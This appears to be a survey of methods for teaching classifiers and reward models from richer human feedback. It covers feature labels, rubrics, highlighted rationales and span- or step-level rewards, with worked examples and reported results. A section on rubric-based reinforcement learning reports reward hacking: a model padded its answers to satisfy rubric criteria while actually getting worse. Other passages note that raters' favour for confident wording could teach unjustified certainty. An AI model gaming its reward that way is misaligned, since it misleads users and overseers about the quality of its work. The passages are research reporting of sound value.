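A classifier trained on only a few labelled documents has little evidence about which words matter most, so it has to spread its weight over many of them. A person can indicate which words should get more weight. With more labelled documents, the classifier can learn this from the data.

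DUALIST's counts make the effect easy to calculate. Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 words and no documents have been labelled yet. Labelling "inning" as a baseball word makes its estimated frequency about 51 times as high in baseball posts as in hockey posts. Without the label, the two frequencies would be equal. Now suppose the program also has 100,000 words of labelled text from each sport, with "inning" occurring 300 times in the baseball posts and 10 times in the hockey posts. The ratio is about 32 to 1 with the feature label and 27 to 1 without it. The label is still correct, but it has less effect because the labelled posts already provide most of the information.

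Raghavan and colleagues found the same pattern when a simulated teacher chose the features. On the earnings task, the best classifier with seven labelled documents used only 512 of 33,378 features. The best number of features grew as more labels arrived, and with 1,000 labelled documents, classifiers generally did best with all the features. A program can't easily make the early selection by itself, because it needs labels it doesn't yet have to find the most useful words. In the tests with people's answers, the F1 gain on cars and motorcycles fell from 0.25 after seven documents to 0.02 after 22, and the gain on earnings halved. On Middle East politics, however, the gain was slightly larger after 22 documents.

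The learner also runs out of useful words to query. In the task with cars and motorcycles, it always queried "car" at some point, usually in the first round, and in 80 per cent of cases it queried "bike" within five rounds. For Hurricane Mitch, querying words for more than ten rounds brought little further gain. When Raghavan and Allan varied the number of words the learner could query, F1 on Reuters news was 0.42 with no words, 0.63 with 40 and 0.65 with 100. Newsgroup posts needed more words, but the gains stopped at about 80.

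Labelling more features can even lower accuracy. Settles found that this happened on Reuters news when a simulated teacher had to label 100 features instead of ten. By then it was labelling words such as "south" as signs of company acquisitions. On the three other collections he tested, adding 90 features helped much more than adding 100 labelled documents. He doubts that people would volunteer words as poor as "south", which is an argument for letting them decide when to stop.

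### Features that are hard to name

A useful feature helps only if the person labelling it recognises it as useful. In the earnings task, "ct" is one of the best clues because it stands for "cents", but one participant marked it "not relevant/don't know" and understood it only when she read the articles. In the TDT collection, machine translation had repeatedly turned "Nobel" into "promises bell", so "bell" was a good sign of a story about the Nobel prizes. Hardly anyone would guess that from the word alone, so Raghavan and Allan showed each word in four passages from the collection.

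Judging which words are relevant can also be easier than labelling documents. Another participant, who had no background in finance, often confused earnings reports with news of acquisitions. She still recognised 14 of the 20 best words and wrongly marked five others, and her choices raised efficiency from 0.10 to 0.29. To mark "shares" as relevant, she only had to see that it would help separate the classes, without knowing which class it indicated.

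Some features are easy to describe but don't correspond to particular words. A reviewer who writes "I have been to this restaurant 3 times. I won't go back" is clearly unhappy, but none of these words is a reliable sign of a bad review. Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano (2024), in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances*, use a language model to detect such features. They give it the review followed by "Overall, the experience is", and it fills in a word such as "terrible". A rule can then label every review that gets this word as negative. Rules can also combine conditions, for example that a text message contains "http" and seems to ask for donations.

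Their system, INTERVAL, proposes rules and asks an expert to accept or reject them. Each accepted rule provisionally labels all the unlabelled texts it covers, and a classifier learns from these and the texts the expert has labelled individually. The language model isn't needed after training.

The researchers tested INTERVAL on six collections, starting with 20 labelled examples per class. With 50 questions about examples and 50 about rules, its average F1 score was 82.8 out of 100. The best method using 100 questions about examples alone reached 76.1. Training on all available labels gave 88.0.

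In a separate test without an expert's judgements, classifiers trained on automatically extracted keyword rules scored 64.6 on average, compared with 77.5 for the richer rules and 76.8 for rules that experts had written. The gap between keyword and richer rules suggests that feature labels were weak in earlier experiments partly because people were restricted to words.

Karamanolakis and colleagues also examined whether a rule's precision (how often it is right) matters more than its coverage (how many texts it applies to). For each collection, they trained classifiers on more than 1,000 combinations of rules and methods, then measured how well precision and coverage predicted the classifiers' performance. Precision mattered more on all six collections, though only slightly more on news topics. This is a reason to prefer feature labels for words like "Mitch", which are more often right, over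 words like "storm", which cover more texts.

In these experiments, a program with access to the true labels judged the rules in place of a person. It accepted any rule that was right for more than a set share of the texts it covered. A real expert would have to estimate this share from a few examples, and might be slow or wrong. The main comparison also assumes that judging a rule takes as long as labelling an example. Karamanolakis and colleagues report that using rules and labelled examples together still beats labelling examples alone when judging a rule takes up to nine times as long. This leaves plenty of room for slow experts, but doesn't account for their mistakes.

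## Naming the features behind people's comparisons

Researchers have tried to identify the feature that decided a comparison by asking people directly, by inferring it from existing comparisons, and by collecting a separate score for each feature instead of an overall verdict.

### Asking which feature decided

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, taught a simulated car how a person wanted it to drive. The person watched two drives through the same traffic, picked the better one, and then said which of seven features was most responsible for the difference. The features included speed, distance from other cars and position in the lane. The learner scores a drive by a weighted sum of these features, and it models the person's answer with the same kind of formula as Jeon and colleagues:

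P(person names feature f) = exp(β × w_f × d_f) / sum of exp(β × w × d) over all seven features

Here w_f is the feature's weight, d_f is how much the two drives differ in that feature, and β is again the person's reliability. Suppose the drives differ by 0.4 in distance from other cars, which has a weight of 2, and by 0.5 in speed, which has a weight of 1. If β is 2.5, the person names distance 47 per cent of the time, speed 22 per cent, and each of the other five features about 6 per cent. If the preferred drive was both faster and further from other cars, this second answer helps show which mattered. It can carry up to 2.8 bits of information, compared with one bit for the comparison.

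In simulations with up to 40 queries, the combined questions produced more accurate weights than comparisons alone. Ten students then answered 20 queries of each kind and judged the resulting cars in ten new traffic situations. They chose the car trained with feature questions 74 per cent of the time. Basu and colleagues matched the number of queries but not the time spent answering them, and they don't report how many queries the feature questions would save.

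The feature question may also have made the comparisons more accurate. In a pilot with a few users, the fitted value of β for comparisons was 1.6 without feature questions and 5.65 with them. At a reward gap of 0.5, users would pick the better drive 69 per cent of the time with the first value and 94 per cent with the second. But with feature questions, the program favoured pairs of drives that differed in only a few ways, and these are probably easier to compare.

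People also need a way to decline the feature question. In a simulation with one set of true weights, allowing "I don't know" as an answer raised the total probability that the learner gave to nearly correct weights from 0.6 to 0.8. But the learner did much worse when it accounted for these possible refusals in choosing its queries, which surprised the researchers.

### Learning from what people leave out

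*Let Me At Least Learn What You Really Like* (2020) combined ratings with features the person liked or disliked. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also used the features people did not mention. In its main task, a learner has to find out which mushrooms a forager prefers. Each mushroom has six features, such as colour, smell and weight. The forager picks the better mushroom, says which is better on each feature, and describes in words which features mattered.

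The learner assumes that the unmentioned features were irrelevant to that choice, so swapping their values between the two mushrooms should not change the preference. Suppose the forager prefers a mushroom with the values (0, 1) to one with (10, 2) and mentions only the first feature. The learner then adds a second comparison, that (0, 2) beats (10, 1). If two mushrooms differ in all six features and the forager mentions two, there are 15 ways to swap one or more of the other four, so one answer gives 15 extra comparisons.

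In simulations, this method needed fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning to reach a given accuracy. The reduction was largest when only one of the six features mattered. Peng and colleagues show the reduction as learning curves but don't quantify it. The method also did better on a flight-booking task in which people wrote descriptions and GPT-4 converted each one into a list of relevant features.

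They then recruited 36 people for the mushroom task, 12 for each kind of question, and each person answered 30 queries. The full method again produced the most accurate rewards, especially when few features mattered. People who used it took no significantly longer than people who gave only comparisons. However, people who compared every feature but wrote no descriptions did take longer, which is odd because they had less to do than people using the full method. With 12 people in a group, the timing results are too uncertain to show that writing descriptions adds no time.

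A reviewer who doesn't mention a feature can also mislead the learner. Suppose a reviewer prefers bridge summary A "because it gives the cost" and doesn't mention A's invented date. The program would move the date to B and add a comparison in which A still wins. Together, the two comparisons teach the learner that invented dates don't matter, although the reviewer may have disliked the date but cared more about the cost. Swapping features is also harder in text than in a table of mushroom properties. Peng and colleagues give the example of swapping how toxic two outputs are.

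### Confident wording and missed errors

The researchers gave the mushroom foragers a scoring rule, so the foragers could look up which features mattered. People judging real answers have to notice the features themselves. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how well they do this. One group of crowdworkers rated answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, while another checked the same answers for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less.

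The researchers then instructed the models to write some answers cautiously and others with authority. They checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error and compared their results with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. Ratings of confidence and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show which caused the other, but either way, a reward model trained on such ratings could learn to reward confidence.

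Asking people about accuracy separately doesn't guarantee that they judge it independently. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These should have scored badly for relevance, but crowdworkers also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. They seem to have let a general impression affect their ratings of individual features.

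Weaker evidence suggests that training makes the problem worse. At the same quality rating, Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command, which was trained on preference scores in a different way. The two models differ in many other respects, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

### Reading features out of existing comparisons

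Another approach is to look for patterns in the choices, without relying on people's explanations of them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this in three steps.

First, a program converts each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. Because the network can use so few, each feature tends to capture one recurring difference, such as the use of emojis.

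Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words. To test the description, a second model uses it to judge 300 other pairs. The researchers discard the feature if these judgements don't correlate with its actual values.

Only the last step uses people's choices. It fits a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, holding the difference in length constant.

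Before anyone pays for labels, the first two steps can show what could be learned from a dataset. Comparisons can't reveal what people think of a feature if no pair of answers differs in it. In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 models, pairs differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, where a single model was prompted to write four answers with diverse values, pairs differed more in content.

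Across seven datasets, the features achieved an average of 67 per cent of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices. Movva and colleagues also checked the features against 5,000 explanations that annotators had written for their own choices. In 60 per cent of cases, at least one of the pair's active features matched the explanation, compared with 33 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features. The features correlate with people's choices but may not have caused them. Even if they didn't, a reward model could still learn them.

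Several of the features would worry someone designing a model. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and the other answer often contained unsafe material. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the chance of winning by 14 percentage points, so a model trained on it could learn to express unjustified certainty.

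In Community Alignment, responses lost 34 points for emphasising environmental sustainability. The annotators were mostly politically centrist or left-leaning, and after reading the examples, the researchers thought sustainability was probably irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise it where it is relevant.

An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), prompts a language model to write principles that would explain a set of comparisons. In Movva and colleagues' tests, their own method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as the earlier one. These included the preference against refusals on LMArena, which the earlier method missed.

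### Changing a feature once it has a name

Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to correct the LMArena data. In the pairs where the feature was strongest, they reversed up to 1,000 of the users' votes so that the refusal won. A reward model trained on the edited data scored 46.2 per cent on a set of safety questions, up from 8.9 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Its accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics, did not change significantly. The researchers made this correction themselves, overruling the users whose preferences the data recorded.

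In *From Weights to Words* (2026), Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas let people edit the features in models of their own preferences. The method starts with reasons that a language model can think of:

1. A program samples pairs of options, such as films, including both similar and very different ones.
2. A language model writes reasons for choosing each option.
3. It condenses these reasons into a few named dimensions, for example "emotional depth".
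4. It judges which of two options is higher on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry model turns these judgements into scores.
5. A regression finds the direction in the embeddings that best predicts each set of scores.

About 900 people took part online, half choosing between films and half between actions in moral dilemmas. Each made 20 choices, and the program used them to estimate ten weights for that person. In two of the three conditions, the program also showed three inferences after each choice, such as that the person loves highly emotional films. People in one of these conditions could keep or remove each inference, while those in the other could change it on a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

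The program averages a person's answers for each dimension to get a list of target weights, w̄. It then chooses the weights w that minimise

loss on the person's choices + (λ/2) × ‖w‖² + (μ/2) × ‖w − w̄‖²

The first term is the same kind of loss used to train a reward model, and the second keeps the weights small. The third pulls the weights towards what the person said, with a strength set by μ. An edit therefore influences a weight, but the person's choices can still pull it back.

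The researchers measured how well each model predicted choices it had not learned from. The table shows the change in accuracy from adding people's edits:

| What people could do | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove an inference | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Change its level | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Edits made the predictions more accurate in three of the four cases, but people preferred the edited summaries of their tastes in all four. A person's approval of an edited profile is therefore poor evidence that the edit improved the predictions. The researchers also chose the μ and λ values used for these accuracy figures after the sessions, because the pull towards people's edits had been too strong in the live version.

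The edits helped most when the program had seen only a few choices, and their advantage shrank as it saw more, as happened with labelled words in text classifiers. Prediction accuracy tests only indirectly whether an edit did what the person meant, since it doesn't check each edited weight. The edited models also had only ten weights each. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the first stage of their method to chatbot answers too, but the 15 dimensions it found captured only 6 per cent of the variation between answers, and no participants edited them. Neither paper tested whether an annotator could reliably correct a language model's reward model this way.

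### Scoring each feature separately

If designers already know which features they care about, they can have each one scored and combine the results. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria by which an output is scored. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a common formula for turning one into a reward:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

For the bridge summaries, a rubric might give 3 points for reporting the vote, 2 for mentioning the repairs, 2 for the cost, and 3 for not adding dates that aren't in the article. Summary A, which has an invented date, scores 7 out of 10, and Summary B, which leaves out the cost, scores 8. The weights fix in advance how much an invented date matters compared with a missing cost, which each labeller would otherwise decide privately.

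A criterion is like a word-level feature label in that someone states once what matters, and the learner applies it to every later text. But a criterion can be more abstract, which makes it harder to check. A program can tell for certain whether a post contains "inning", whereas another language model usually has to judge whether a summary "explains why the bridge will close", and that model can be wrong.

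The people who will use the finished system often don't write the criteria, either. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) has a language model produce the whole rubric. The model reads an instruction along with answers of varying quality, lists the ways an answer could fail as yes-or-no questions, and rates each question's importance from 0 to 100. A judge model scores every answer on every question 25 times and averages the results. A short program also checks exact requirements, such as the number of commas.

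The weighted total then decides which of two answers is better, and DPO trains the language model on the pair. The detailed scores thus end up as an ordinary comparison, although they also help to select the pairs with the clearest differences. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on pairs chosen in several ways:

| How the better answer was chosen | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
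| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Skywork, a reward model with a single score | 68.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM, a reward model that mixes several attribute scores | 70.2 | 83.5 |
| Judge model, one overall score | 68.9 | 76.1 |
| Same judge, four fixed qualities | 69.1 | 80.0 |
| Same judge, a checklist for each instruction | 72.6 | 84.1 |

The IFEval column gives the percentage of prompts for which an answer met every formatting requirement under strict marking. InFoBench measures the percentage of requirements met in more open-ended tasks. The rows with the same judge are the most informative because they hold the judge's general ability constant. Giving that judge a checklist raised the InFoBench result from 76.1 to 84.1, though some of the gain may come from the checking programs. Checklists were the only method that improved results on all five of the paper's benchmarks, but Skywork scored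 highest by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, which uses more general requests.

*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) also found that the better format depends on the task. It measured how often different judges picked the better answer. On three general benchmarks, a Skywork reward model averaged 90.3, a judge with learned rubrics 87.2, and a judge without rubrics 87.0. On one benchmark's precise-instruction questions, the judge with rubrics scored 81.9 and Skywork 64.1, but on its safety questions, the judge with rubrics scored 72.4 and Skywork 96.7. Skywork's developers had trained it on preference data specifically about safety, so the safety gap doesn't show that rubrics are inherently worse for judging safety.

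Judging with a rubric depends heavily on the quality of its criteria. *RubricBench* (2026) contains 1,147 comparisons with human-written rubrics and reports a 27 per cent gap in accuracy between judging with these rubrics and judging with model-written ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models captured some of the general intent of human-written medical rubrics but missed their fine-grained clinical criteria. Showing a model examples of human rubrics for similar questions helped. People giving feature labels also sometimes overlooked a useful word, but a classifier could still learn that word from labelled documents. By contrast, a reward that consists only of a rubric gives no credit for anything the rubric omits.

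### When the model writes for the rubric

A language model in training changes what it writes in response to its scores, so it can exploit any weakness in the scoring, whereas emails stay the same when someone tells a classifier which words matter. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two such weaknesses. The judge may credit an answer for criteria it doesn't meet, though using a stronger judge can partly correct this. Or the rubric may leave out something important, such as conciseness, so the scores are flawed even when the judge applies the rubric correctly.

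*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case of the second kind. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight was on statements that an answer should contain, such as a particular fact about blood volume in pregnancy. During training, the model began writing longer answers with more claims, and the share of these criteria it met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent. A judge using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. They also rated the trained model's answers less accurate and much less concise.

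The checklist researchers had a similar problem in early experiments, when their model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. They added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material. Someone has to notice a fault before it can be fixed this way, whereas a person comparing two whole answers can mark one down for rambling even if nobody has listed that as a criterion.

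A reward model can also learn from both kinds of judgement. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) uses one shared network with an output for overall preference and separate outputs for attributes such as correctness and coherence. The paper's theoretical argument assumes that overall preference and the combined attribute scores tend to rise together. They moved in opposite directions in the survey's example of padded answers, so the assumption may fail on text from a model that has learned to exploit the attribute scores.

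## Marking the parts that matter, from highlighted reasons to span-level rewards

Rubric scores and overall preferences apply to a whole answer, while marks on the text also record where a merit or fault lies. In this literature, people first highlighted rationales in texts written by other people, and later marked language models' answers.

### Deleting the reason for a label

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, worked with 2,000 film reviews, half favourable and half unfavourable. An annotator highlighted the phrases that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film, about 8.5 per review. For each phrase, a program made a copy of the review without that phrase. If the phrase was a reason for the label, a good classifier should be less confident about the copy than about the original.

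The classifier was a linear SVM, like the one that Raghavan and colleagues used. Training looks for the weights w that minimise

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of all ξᵢ) + C′ × (sum of all ξᵢⱼ)

while satisfying two kinds of constraint:

yᵢ × (w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ, for every review i

yᵢ × (w · xᵢ − w · vᵢⱼ) ≥ μ × (1 − ξᵢⱼ), for every highlighted phrase j in review i

Here xᵢ records which words the review contains, vᵢⱼ does the same for the copy without phrase j, and yᵢ is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The first constraint is the usual one, that each review should fall clearly on the correct side. The second requires the review's total to move towards the other class by at least μ when phrase j is removed. The ξ terms, which are never negative, let training violate a constraint in return for a penalty, which C sets for labels and C′ for rationales.

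Suppose μ is 0.2 and a favourable review has a total of 1.1. Deleting "the romance was enchanting" must lower the total to 0.9 or less. The classifier records only whether a word occurs in a review, and "the" and "was" also occur elsewhere in this one, so the deletion removes only "romance" and "enchanting". Together, these two words must contribute at least 0.2. The annotator doesn't have to know that the classifier uses individual words as features, or decide whether "romance" is a good sign in reviews generally, as someone giving a feature label would.

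With 1,600 training reviews, rationales raised accuracy on 200 test reviews from 88.5 to 92.2 per cent, cutting errors by about a third. When only half of the training reviews had rationales, accuracy was 91.7 per cent.

Zaidan and colleagues also timed four people. Three took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long when they highlighted reasons as when they only chose a label, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long. With 800 labelled reviews, half of them highlighted, accuracy was 89.2 per cent, against 88.5 per cent for 1,600 reviews with labels alone. If highlighting doubles the time per review, the partly highlighted set takes as long as labelling 1,200 reviews, so highlighting is the better use of time. At the fourth person's pace, it takes as long as labelling 2,200, and the advantage is gone. The training highlights came from one of the researchers, who already knew each review's correct label, so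 other people's highlights might be less useful.

Annotators highlighted different amounts, from 5 to 11 phrases per review, but between 76 and 91 per cent of each annotator's phrases overlapped with someone else's. Annotators used a few phrases as evidence for both labels. For example, one marked a sentence saying that a film came together despite its numerous flaws as a reason to see it, and another marked part of the same sentence as a reason not to.

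The method treats every highlight as equally good evidence. *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) instead models how a particular annotator who knew the true weights would choose what to highlight. The learner can then infer the weights from the highlights, allowing for that annotator's habits.

### Marking what the model should ignore

People can also mark what should not influence a prediction. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would return to hospital. It learned that asthma lowered the risk, because patients with asthma had received better care. The labels were accurate, so more of them from the same hospitals would have reinforced the mistake.

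Their method uses the input gradient, which measures how strongly a prediction responds to a small change in one input value. The loss is

loss on the labels + λ × (sum over marked inputs of the squared gradient) + a penalty on large weights

More precisely, it is the gradient of the summed logarithms of the class probabilities. If this gradient is 0.2 for a marked pixel, the pixel adds 0.2²λ = 0.04λ to the loss, or 40 at the researchers' usual setting of λ = 1,000. Training can reduce this penalty only by making the prediction less sensitive to the pixel. Ross and colleagues penalise large gradients on irrelevant inputs instead of requiring large ones on relevant inputs, because a model that already predicts with high confidence should respond little to small changes anywhere in the input.

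To test the method, they added a small grey square to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, while in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6 per cent of the training images right but only 55 per cent of the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, the level the same network reaches on unaltered digits.

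The usual way to choose λ, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data, can fail here. Held-out data from the same source contain the same misleading square, so the best-scoring value may be one that ignores the marks. Ross and colleagues recommend making the label term and the gradient term about equally large.

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) turns such marks into training examples, so its method works with any classifier. The learner picks an example, predicts its class and shows which parts influenced the prediction most. If the class is right but the reasons are wrong, the user marks the parts that should not have mattered. The program then makes copies of the example with those parts altered and gives them the same label. Changing a marked part should therefore make no difference to the prediction, whereas in the film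 reviews deleting a marked phrase should make the classifier less confident.

Adding one altered copy of each training image raised accuracy from 48 to 82 per cent on images of clothing with the same kind of misleading square. The gradient penalty reached 85 per cent, and adding more copies per image did slightly better.

The effect also depended on the classifier. Teso and Kersting trained SVMs on small coloured images in which either of two rules fitted every label. Marks had little effect on an SVM that penalised squared weights, because it could keep using both rules. They clearly influenced an SVM that penalised the absolute values of the weights, a penalty that favours using few features.

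In both papers' tests with misleading squares, no person supplied the marks. The researchers had added the squares themselves and knew exactly where they were, so the experiments show what correct and complete marks can do, not whether people would notice such a shortcut. Ross and colleagues also tried a method that needs no marks. They trained one network, then trained another with a penalty for relying on the inputs the first had used most. On the digits, the second network already reached normal accuracy. An expert would only have to look at a few finished models and choose the one with the best reasons.

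### Where rationales helped little

Several other teams had less success on ordinary data. *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2016) had applied the idea to neural networks, using whole sentences as rationales. But Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, write that learning from rationales "has proven elusive in practice". They found that training a model to match people's highlights as closely as possible isn't necessarily the best way to improve its labels. Some highlights also leave out information that the model needs. Methods designed to account for these problems improved results on all three of their datasets, by 3 per cent on the reading-comprehension dataset MultiRC.

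*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found that a high sufficiency score, which means a rationale is enough by itself to predict the label, doesn't predict that the rationale will improve classification. Keeping only sufficient rationales therefore may not help.

*Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) used rationales from medical experts to classify pathology reports by where a patient's cancer began. The gains were modest and inconsistent, even with sufficient rationales. Training on more reports helped more, the opposite of the trade-off in the film reviews. According to the paper, the experts' effort may not have been worth it.

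Even where rationales help, they may not have to come from people. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports, "rather unexpectedly", that rationales generated by a program were as helpful as human ones. A program can plausibly find the phrases in a review that express an opinion, but it would be much less likely to know that asthma patients had received better care.

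These results suggest that rationales help most when several explanations fit the labels, as with the grey squares. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) found that training on rationales also improved the passages a classifier selected to justify its decisions, according to human judges.

### Three kinds of error in a model's answer

Wu and colleagues asked 15 crowdworkers, selected from about 70 applicants, to mark errors in a language model's answers and to correct each answer. The model answered factual questions from Wikipedia passages, after learning from 1,000 human-written answers to different questions. Marking and correcting together took the workers six minutes per question.

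| Error | Text that receives one score | Agreement between two workers |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence, divided at commas and semicolons | 83% |
| False, or not verifiable from the passages | Sentence | 92% |
| Information missing | Whole answer | 85% |

Workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error started and ended, so the researchers used the marks only to decide whether each piece of text contained an error. Nearly half of the sentence parts in the training data had an error of the first kind, so two people marking at random would agree on about 50 per cent of them. Wu and colleagues report that workers agreed more on each kind of error than on overall comparisons, and attribute this to the more concrete definitions of the errors.

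Each kind of error has its own reward model. The first two give +1 to a piece of text that seems free of the error and −1 to one that seems to contain it. The third, the only one trained on comparisons, scores the whole answer for completeness. A program built its comparison pairs by checking how much of the information in a worker's corrected answer each sampled answer covered. The completeness model was correct on 70.9 per cent of its test pairs, while a reward model trained on overall preferences was correct on 57.2 per cent of its own, where guessing would give 50.

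### Where the rewards go

Ordinary RLHF gives its reward at the last token of an answer. Wu and colleagues give one at the end of every scored piece of text:

reward at token t = sum over the three reward models of (weight × score of the piece ending at t) − β × log(P(t) / P₀(t))

P(t) is the probability the model gives the token, and P₀(t) is the probability the starting model gives it. The last term is therefore the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

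Take a three-sentence version of the bridge summary:

1. The council voted to close the bridge.
2. The vote took place on 12 March.
3. The bridge needs repairs.

The second sentence is the false one. Suppose the reward models judge every sentence correctly, and the summary scores 0.2 for completeness. Leaving out the penalty, the rewards are:

| End of sentence | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Reward |
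|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 × 1 | 0.5 × 1 | – | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.3 × 1 | 0.5 × (−1) | – | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.3 × 1 | 0.5 × 1 | 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.86 |

The total is 1.46. PPO compares rewards with the value network's estimate of the reward still to come. If that estimate is 0.6 for each sentence, the first sentence's reward is 0.2 above it, the second's is 0.8 below, and the third's is 0.26 above. PPO passes each difference back to the earlier tokens, and in these experiments the amount passed back shrank by at least 5 per cent per token. The words just before the end of the false sentence, which include the date, therefore receive most of the penalty.

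Suppose instead that the same 1.46 arrives as a single reward at the end of the summary. The value network predicted 1.8, so the difference is −0.34. Unless the network's prediction had already dropped at the false date, PPO passes this difference back from the end, and the third sentence, which is true, is penalized slightly more than the second.

### Marks against comparisons

Wu and colleagues trained one model with these rewards and another with ordinary RLHF, using comparisons from the same crowdworkers. They also trained a model to imitate human-written answers to all the training questions, which are much slower to collect. The table gives the scores that the three reward models assigned on test questions:

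| Training | Parts without irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| All human-written answers | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 |
| Comparisons | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Marked errors | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

These scores favour the last model, because it trained against the same reward models that produced them. But people who marked 200 answers from each model found similar trends. Training on comparisons reduced factual errors but made answers less relevant than before, while training on marks reduced factual errors further without making answers less relevant. On completeness, people preferred the model trained on marks in 19.5 per cent of cases and the one trained on comparisons in 9.5 per cent, with ties in the rest.

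Marks clearly reduced the errors that people had marked, but it is uncertain whether people liked the answers better overall. They judged the model trained on marks better for 61 of 200 answers (30.5 per cent) and worse for 49 (24.5 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The two models differed in several ways, since marks show both the kind of error and its location. A second experiment tested location alone. An existing program scored text for toxicity, so no one had to mark anything. The model received either one score for a finished text or a reward after each sentence for how much that sentence had changed the score. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards, which also reduced fluency less. Both methods used the same scorer, so the advantage of the sentence rewards came from their placement.

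Separate reward models also showed how the goals conflicted. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, the average answer length grew from about 102 to 179 as the model copied large amounts from the passages, much like the "smart copier" of 2019. When they removed the reward for facts, answers became shorter and often false. Someone has to decide how to weigh these qualities. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the share of sentences without factual errors from 76 to 86 per cent, but made answers longer and less relevant.

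### Marks as instructions for a rewrite

CH-Wang and colleagues didn't train a reward model on marks but turned the rewrites of disliked passages into comparisons. Four people then judged answers from the resulting models, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players:

| What the model learned from | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No further training | 1383 |
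| People's choices between two answers | 1465 |
| A rewrite of the first disliked passage | 1525 |
| A rewrite of all disliked passages at once | 1612 |
| One pair for each rewritten passage | 1634 |

The last method's 169-point lead over people's choices means that judges would prefer its answers about 73 per cent of the time. This estimate is rough, because it rests on only 263 judgements across all the models, and the confidence interval for the lead runs from 4 to 247 points. The last method still reached 1620 when the researchers cut its 1,303 pairs to 277, the number the other methods had, so having more pairs wasn't the main reason for the improvement.

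It's less clear how much of the improvement came from the human marks. The experiment did not include rewrites without marks, and a second draft may be better than the first even without them. CH-Wang and colleagues say that a language model could in principle supply the marks too, but they had not tried it. They also found that DPO sometimes broke down completely on pairs that differed by one small edit, which supports Pukdee and colleagues' warning about training on edits as ordinary comparisons. They instead used a related method designed for such pairs.

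### Marking steps in a solution

For mathematics, people have marked steps instead of spans. A model can reach the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out, and a reward for the final answer then reinforces both. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, while an *outcome reward model* scores only the result. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the usual training method. A person labels each step c = 1 if it is correct and c = 0 if not, and the loss is the cross-entropy, which can be written as

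sum over steps of −[c × log p + (1 − c) × log(1 − p)]

where p is the probability of correctness that the reward model gives the step. Assigning 0.9 to a wrong step costs 2.30, while assigning it 0.1 costs 0.11.

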